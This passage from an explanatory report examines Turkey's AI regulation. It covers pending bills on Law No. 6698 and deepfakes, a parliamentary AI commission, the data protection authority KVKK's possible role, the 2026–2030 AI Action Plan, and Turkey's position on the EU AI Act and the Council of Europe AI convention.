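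The part on Law No. 6698 is the most important for the KVKK and the least thought through. It would require data sets for AI to be anonymous, non-discriminatory and legitimate, and would treat using a discriminatory one as a breach of data security. But Law No. 6698 does not apply to anonymous data. Read literally, the new rule would forbid training AI on personal data even with people's explicit consent, so a hospital could no longer train a model on the identifiable scans of patients who had agreed to it. The ban on discriminatory data has more merit, but developers often need to know people's sex or ethnic origin to find out whether a model discriminates.

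The January 2026 bill is much narrower. It would add one paragraph to Article 18, the article on fines in Law No. 6698. According to CMS's *Türkiye proposes amendment to data protection law introducing platform liability*, a platform that allows people to share AI-generated audio, images or text without the consent of the person concerned would pay 5% of its turnover in the previous financial year for each item. The rate is fixed, so a platform with a turnover of $10 billion would owe $500 million for one post, about 1,400 times the KVKK's maximum fine for 2026, and its whole turnover for twenty posts.

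CMS's *Türkiye's parliament receives first criminal regulation on AI-generated content* describes the December 2025 bill, which would apply the Penal Code's article on misleading information to people who post AI content without a label. That article carries one to three years in prison. *Yapay Zekâ, Otomasyon ve Sosyal Dönüşüm Uyum Fonu Kurulması Hakkında Kanun Teklifi* (2026), proposed in June 2026 by Lütfü Türkkan of the opposition İYİ Party, would create a fund to help society adjust to AI and automation. It went to the industry committee.

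### How the bills would treat a deepfake

If a former pupil posts a pornographic deepfake of a schoolteacher in Konya on a social network, she can already go to court, because the video violates her rights over her own image. *Yapay Zekâ Tabanlı Sahte Dijital İçeriklerle (Deepfake) Görüntü ve Ses Üzerindeki Hakkın* (Özgül, 2026) is about these rights. Her main problem is speed, since thousands of people may see the video before a judge reviews it.

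The November bill would help her with this. Gide's *Draft Law on Measures Concerning AI-Generated Content* says that access to the video would have to end within six hours, and that the uploader and the AI system's developer would share responsibility for this. CBC Law, however, reads the six hours as the deadline for carrying out a blocking or removal decision, so she would still need to obtain one first. If the pupil ran a free model on his own laptop, the developer may also be unable to do anything, because it has no access to the laptop or the social network.

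The labelling rule would do little to help her. The pupil would have to mark the video "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" or risk a fine of TRY 500,000 to 5 million from the BTK. A labelled video would still humiliate her, and any fine would go to the state.

Under the January bill, the pupil would pay nothing, and the platform would face the 5% fine from the KVKK. The bill sets no deadline for taking the video down, although a platform facing such a fine would probably remove it as soon as she complained. The platform might also remove much else, because it cannot reliably tell which videos come from AI or whether the people in them consented, and deleting anything doubtful would be safest. As CMS describes the bill, a post does not have to be false or harmful to trigger the fine. An AI-written summary of a minister's speech could be enough if the minister had not consented. The sponsors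 deny that they intend to restrict free expression, but the text has no exception for satire or news.

The November bill would help the teacher more than the other bill, mainly because of its six-hour deadline. Neither bill would compensate her, or help her if the pupil had made the same video with ordinary editing software. A rule against fake sexual images of real people, whatever tool was used, would cover her case more directly without restricting political content.

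### The parliamentary commission

While these bills were pending, parliament also held an inquiry into AI. On 2 October 2024 it decided to set up a research commission on the benefits of AI, its legal basis and its risks. The commission started work on 7 January 2025 with a three-month term. *Türkiye'nin Yapay Zeka Hukuku* (2025), an analysis from SETA, a think tank close to the government, took the commission as a sign that parliament wanted a comprehensive AI law, arguing that the work on benefits and risks also depended on a legal basis. That reading was optimistic, because research commissions collect information and their reports are not binding.

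The commission, chaired by Fatih Dönmez, held its last meeting on 13 May 2025, according to TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2025). The press covered its 860-page draft report in 2026. The draft recommends a Turkey-specific AI law, a national AI authority and a permanent parliamentary commission on advanced technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye's parliamentary commission calls for new AI laws to lead globally*. The commission does not want Turkey to copy foreign rules, and it proposes banning AI systems that manipulate human will or push people into actions they would not otherwise take. Without a tight definition, the ban could cover most online advertising.

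The newspaper's summary doesn't mention a role for the KVKK or any dissenting opinions. A report of that length may well contain both, but a role for the KVKK was clearly not among the main recommendations. The KVKK's work already covers the commission's concerns about patients' and pupils' data, so a new authority would overlap with it from the start.

### A new authority or a larger KVKK?

The commission is the most prominent supporter of a separate authority. In *Türk İdari Teşkilatında Yapay Zeka Alanında Düzenleyici ve Denetleyici Kurum İhtiyacı*, Baydemir (2024) also sees a need for a dedicated AI regulator. The main argument for one is that the KVKK's mandate covers only personal data. A new authority could hire engineers to test whether systems are safe, keep the register of high-risk systems that the 2024 bill assigned to no one, and give companies a single place to ask questions.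 If its statute allowed, it could also fine public institutions, which the KVKK's Board cannot do.

Hardly anyone openly proposes to make the KVKK Turkey's AI regulator. The sponsors of the November and January bills indirectly support a larger role for it by proposing new rules for it to enforce. The practical case for making it the regulator is fairly strong, though. The KVKK has staff, a complaints procedure and open investigations into Google and xAI, while a new authority might need two or three years before its first decision. Many of the AI systems that affect people most, such as those for credit, hiring and social aid, use personal data, which the KVKK already regulates. The law also provides for the KVKK's independence, while a new authority might well end up under the President.

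However, the KVKK's caseload is rising, and its expertise is mostly legal. Data protection also conflicts with some safety work. A regulator that wants companies to hold less data is not the obvious choice to judge whether a cancer-detection model was trained on data from enough patients.

Dividing the work would probably be better than either option alone. The KVKK could oversee automated decisions about people, the existing sector regulators could oversee product safety, and a small technical body, such as TÜBİTAK's AI Institute, could run tests for all of them. This arrangement would be less tidy than a single authority, but it could start much sooner.

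### The government's own route

The government has not adopted the commission's idea of a national AI authority. Its AI Action Plan 2026–2030 deals with regulation in Action 4, which provides for a national "legal-ethical framework" that takes the EU's risk-based approach into account. That sits awkwardly with the commission's wish for home-grown rules. Duties would rise with the risk:

1. Low-risk applications would need only a simple checklist.
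2. Medium-risk ones would need a short algorithmic impact assessment, a written study of whom the system could harm and how.
3. High-impact systems would need a longer assessment, a public "model card" summarising what the system is and does, and a detailed technical file for the regulators.

The high-impact category covers fields such as health, credit, employment, social aid and justice, as well as systems that directly affect vulnerable groups. This list is more useful than the 2024 bill because the maker of the X-ray software could see from it that the software is high-impact.

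Model cards could matter most in the public sector, where the KVKK is weakest. If a ministry used an algorithm to rank applications for social aid, a rejected family could at least read what the system was for, and a journalist could check whether the ministry used it for something else. The government wants every new high-impact AI system in public institutions to have an assessment and a model card by about August 2027. The target does not cover private systems or those already in use.

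Action 4 also calls for aligning data protection law more closely with the EU's data protection regulation, through a duty to explain automated decisions, rules on personal data in model training, and conditions for transfers abroad. The duty to explain would fill a gap, since Article 11 of Law No. 6698 lets people object to an automated result but does not expressly entitle them to the reasons. If parliament wrote these rules into Law No. 6698, the KVKK would gain considerable power over AI without becoming an AI authority.

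The plan is based on a circular, so none of this can bind private companies without a statute. Action 4 sets no date for a bill, and the governing party seems not to have submitted one to parliament by early December 2026.

On 30 November, Faruk Bilir, the head of the KVKK, called for an AI-specific statute, which suggests that none was moving through committee at the time. According to Haberler, he was speaking to a university audience rather than making a legislative proposal. His view still carries weight because the KVKK has to handle AI complaints under a law from 2016.

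## Where does Turkey stand on the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention?

Turkey is not an EU member, so the EU's 2024 AI Act does not apply inside the country, but it does apply to Turkish companies that sell AI systems in the EU. The Turkish government planned to align its own law with the Act by the end of September 2026 but missed that date. As of 23 October 2026, Turkey had not signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which Turkish officials had helped to negotiate.

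### A Turkish company with a German customer

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes strict obligations on "high-risk" systems and requires little more than transparency for most others. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it applies to anyone who places AI on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers a non-EU company whose system runs outside the EU if somebody uses the output in the EU.

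Suppose a company in Ankara makes software that ranks job applicants, and a car-parts manufacturer in Stuttgart buys it. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Ankara company would have a provider's full duties. Running the software on a server in Turkey would not help, because the manufacturer would still use the ranking in Germany. The company would have to:

- manage the system's risks, check its training data for bias and write detailed technical documentation
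- design the software so that it keeps logs and a recruiter can understand and overrule its rankings
- assess the software against the Act's requirements, put the CE mark on it and register it in an EU database
- appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact

The manufacturer also has duties, such as telling applicants that it uses the software. If the Ankara company breaches the high-risk duties, it could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher if it is a large company and whichever is lower if it is a small one.

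The duties for hiring software do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament had approved the delay by 423 votes to 57 so that the necessary standards would be ready first, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

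| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on the Ankara company |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses | It cannot offer a feature that infers applicants' emotions from video interviews |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models | None, unless it builds such a model |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties | A chatbot that interviews applicants has to make clear that it is a machine |
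| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child abuse material | None |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | All the duties listed above |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | None, but they affect makers of medical devices |

The amendment left the existing bans and the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. It also added the two bans of December 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes them. Software already on the EU market in December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its maker significantly changes the design, which gives little assurance to a company that updates its product every few weeks.

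### The missed deadline

If an employer in Izmir buys the same software, the Ankara company does not have to assess or register it. Turkey's general laws apply instead, above all Law No. 6698.

The government has said for some time that it wants to align Turkish law with the EU AI Act. On 4 February 2025 Yusuf Tancan, acting head of the Digital Transformation Office, told the parliamentary commission on AI that his office and the industry ministry were drafting legislation to do this. According to the TBMM minutes, he argued that alignment was important for certifying and inspecting Turkish AI products bound for the EU, and would help determine how well their makers could compete there.

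His argument is stronger for some products than for others. The Ankara company can assess its hiring software itself, regardless of Turkish law. A medical device that uses AI usually needs a certificate from an independent testing body. Turkish bodies can issue EU certificates for many products because Turkey has adopted the EU's product rules under its customs union with the EU. If Turkey does not also adopt the AI rules, a Turkish device maker may need a testing body in an EU country.

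The President abolished Tancan's office the following month, but the commitment reappeared, with a date, in September 2025 in the Medium-Term Programme 2026–2028, the government's three-year economic plan. The programme included plans to harmonise Turkish legislation with the AI Act by the third quarter of 2026, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The guide, written by lawyers in Istanbul, counted this among the "most concrete executive commitments to date" on AI.

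The quarter ended on 30 September with no AI statute in force and apparently no government bill before parliament. The AI Action Plan 2026–2030, which took effect six weeks earlier, counts as harmonisation only on a generous reading because, unlike the AI Act, it cannot bind private companies. The government therefore missed its deadline, but this has no legal consequence because the programme is only a plan.

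The date was never realistic. Turkey had given itself about one year, while the EU needed more than three to get from the first proposal to the finished Act, and then postponed the hardest part, the high-risk duties. A Turkish law that copied the Act's original timetable would also have imposed those duties on Turkish companies well before their European competitors had to meet them. That would have been a decent reason to wait, though the government does not seem to have given it.

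### Alignment or selective borrowing?

The Action Plan's "proportionate risk" approach, with its three levels of duties, resembles the AI Act. Both the Turkish list of high-impact systems and the EU's high-risk list include education, employment, credit, biometric recognition, policing and justice. The Turkish list adds applications that directly affect children. It does not name critical infrastructure or border control, which the EU list includes, although "vulnerable groups" might cover refugees.

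Turkey is also borrowing the regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test a product under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply. The AI Act requires EU countries to provide sandboxes. Turkey's industry ministry (Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı) wants them in at least five priority sectors. The banking regulator and the Credit Bureau already run a test environment for financial institutions' AI models, according to Chambers.

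The main difference is legal force. In the plan's first 12 months, the ministry aims to produce a guide to proportionate risk, with an annex for each sector, which the Ankara company would not have to follow. The ministry is also looking for models outside the EU, and wants to develop common standards with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Organization of Turkic States, which includes Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan.

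Chambers describes Turkey's approach as "hybrid", meaning that it favours innovation with some risk-based elements. In EU usage, alignment means that a candidate country adopts the EU's rules closely enough for lawyers in Ankara and Berlin to give a client the same answer. Turkey has so far borrowed selectively, adopting the idea of risk levels and some of the paperwork.

Borrowing selectively from the AI Act is a defensible choice. Turkey's EU membership talks have been at a standstill since 2018, so full alignment would mean copying a law on which Turkey has no vote, and updating the copy whenever the EU amends it. Selective borrowing also lets Turkey take only the better parts, but it can leave out too much. The parliamentary commission's broad ban on manipulative AI, for example, omits the AI Act's condition that the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

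A separate Turkish system would mostly burden exporters, because they might have to document the same software twice. The ministry could avoid much of this duplication by accepting the EU's technical file wherever a Turkish regulator asks for one.

### Data protection

Turkey has aligned its law with the EU's before, with mixed results. It modelled Law No. 6698 on the EU's 1995 data protection directive. A month after parliament passed the law, the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018.

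The difference matters for automated decisions, such as when the hiring software rejects one applicant in Stuttgart and another in Izmir without a recruiter looking at either file.

- The GDPR forbids the Stuttgart decision unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the applicant has explicitly consented. The applicant in Izmir can only object afterwards, under Article 11 of Law No. 6698.
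- Where the GDPR allows the decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the Stuttgart applicant can insist that a person review it, give her own view and contest the result. Article 11 does not specify what an employer has to do with an objection.
- The Stuttgart applicant is entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company has to explain intelligibly how it used the person's data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. Law No. 6698 has no express equivalent.
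- The German manufacturer has to carry out an impact assessment before it uses such a system. The KVKK only recommends one.

The GDPR has the same "solely" loophole as Article 11, but in 2023 the Court of Justice narrowed it in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The KVKK's Board could read Article 11 the same way, but EU judgments do not bind it.

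Parliament brought Law No. 6698 closer to the GDPR in March 2024, with amendments that took effect on 1 June of that year. They changed three parts of the law:

1. Sensitive data: the amendments added grounds for processing it without consent. An employer may now do so where its legal duties in employment require it. Hiring software could record a disability, for instance, because larger Turkish employers have to meet a quota for disabled workers.
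2. Transfers abroad: companies had mostly relied on people's explicit consent or on the Board's approval. They can now sign a standard contract and notify the KVKK within five working days. This matters for AI because so many Turkish companies use models that run on foreign servers.
3. Appeals: companies now challenge the Board's fines in the administrative courts, which review public agencies every day, and no longer before criminal judges.

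The amendments did not change Article 11. They were useful, but they mainly helped companies that process data and did little for people rejected by an algorithm.

The AI Action Plan would fill some of the gaps left by the 2024 amendments to Law No. 6698, including the lack of a duty to explain. But closer alignment with the GDPR is not among Action 4's targets for the first 12 months, and the earlier reform suggests it may be slow. In its Human Rights Action Plan of March 2021, the government promised to bring the law into line with EU standards, and the amendments, which did so only partially, came three years later.

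In 2016 the European Commission, the EU's executive, reviewed the conditions for letting Turks travel to the EU without visas. It asked Turkey to make sure that the KVKK could act independently and that the data protection law covered the police. The 2024 amendments did neither, leaving the appointment of the Board's members and the exemptions in Article 28 unchanged.

The EU has not recognised Turkey's data protection as adequate, so the manufacturer in Stuttgart needs an extra safeguard, usually a standard contract, before it can send applicants' CVs to the Ankara company. It would not need this safeguard for a supplier in Britain or Japan.

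### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU, and Turkey was one of its earliest members. Its Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The organisation describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

The convention binds states, which must change their laws and practice where necessary. According to the Council of Europe, AI systems must comply with principles such as human dignity, equality, privacy and transparency throughout their life cycle. States must assess the risks repeatedly and be able to ban particular uses.

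The convention also gives individuals ways to challenge decisions made by AI systems. If a ministry's algorithm rejected a student's scholarship application and this significantly affected her rights, the state would have to document the system, give her enough information to challenge the decision and let her complain to a competent authority. People should also be told when they are dealing with a machine.

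The rules for private companies are looser. A state can apply the convention's obligations to them directly or take "other measures" that serve the same purpose. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty register, lists states' declarations on this choice. Norway applies the obligations directly, the EU does so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures" without saying which. Turkey has no AI statute, so if it joined now it would probably have to make a promise like Ukraine's.

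States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Turkish intelligence services would therefore probably be exempt, as they largely are from Law No. 6698. A conference of the member states reviews how each of them applies the convention and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anybody.

According to Chambers, Turkey sat on the committee that studied the idea of a Council of Europe convention between 2019 and 2021, and in 2022 it joined the committee that drafted the text. Tancan told the parliamentary commission that the Digital Transformation Office had conducted all the negotiations for Turkey and held a seat on the drafting committee's bureau, its steering group.

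At the same meeting, Yunus Emre, a member of parliament for Istanbul, said that as far as he knew Turkey had not yet signed the convention. Tancan replied that his office was preparing the signature with the foreign ministry and that Turkey would sign soon, according to the TBMM minutes.

More than 20 months later, Turkey had still not signed the Council of Europe convention. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Overheid.nl listed the same 21 signatories on 23 October, and Turkey was not among them, so online claims that it has signed are wrong. The Turkish government does not seem to have given a public reason for not signing.

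Turkey has not signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The EU signed for its 27 members, and 15 of the other 19 Council of Europe members have signed for themselves, leaving only Turkey, Azerbaijan, Monaco and Serbia. Most of the countries that hope to join the EU have signed, including Ukraine, Moldova and Albania.

Turkey has lost little so far by not joining the convention, because it is not yet in force. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe countries, and takes effect at least three months later. By 23 October only the EU had ratified it.

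Signing the convention would change little in Turkey unless the country also ratified it. Under Article 90 of the Turkish constitution, a ratified treaty on fundamental rights prevails over a conflicting statute. If Turkey ratified the convention, the student with the rejected scholarship could rely on it in a Turkish court, even against a ministry that the KVKK's Board cannot fine. Turkey would also have to name at least one independent body, with enough powers and expertise, to oversee its compliance. The KVKK would be an obvious candidate, but it would need more power over public institutions than Law No. 6698 gives it.
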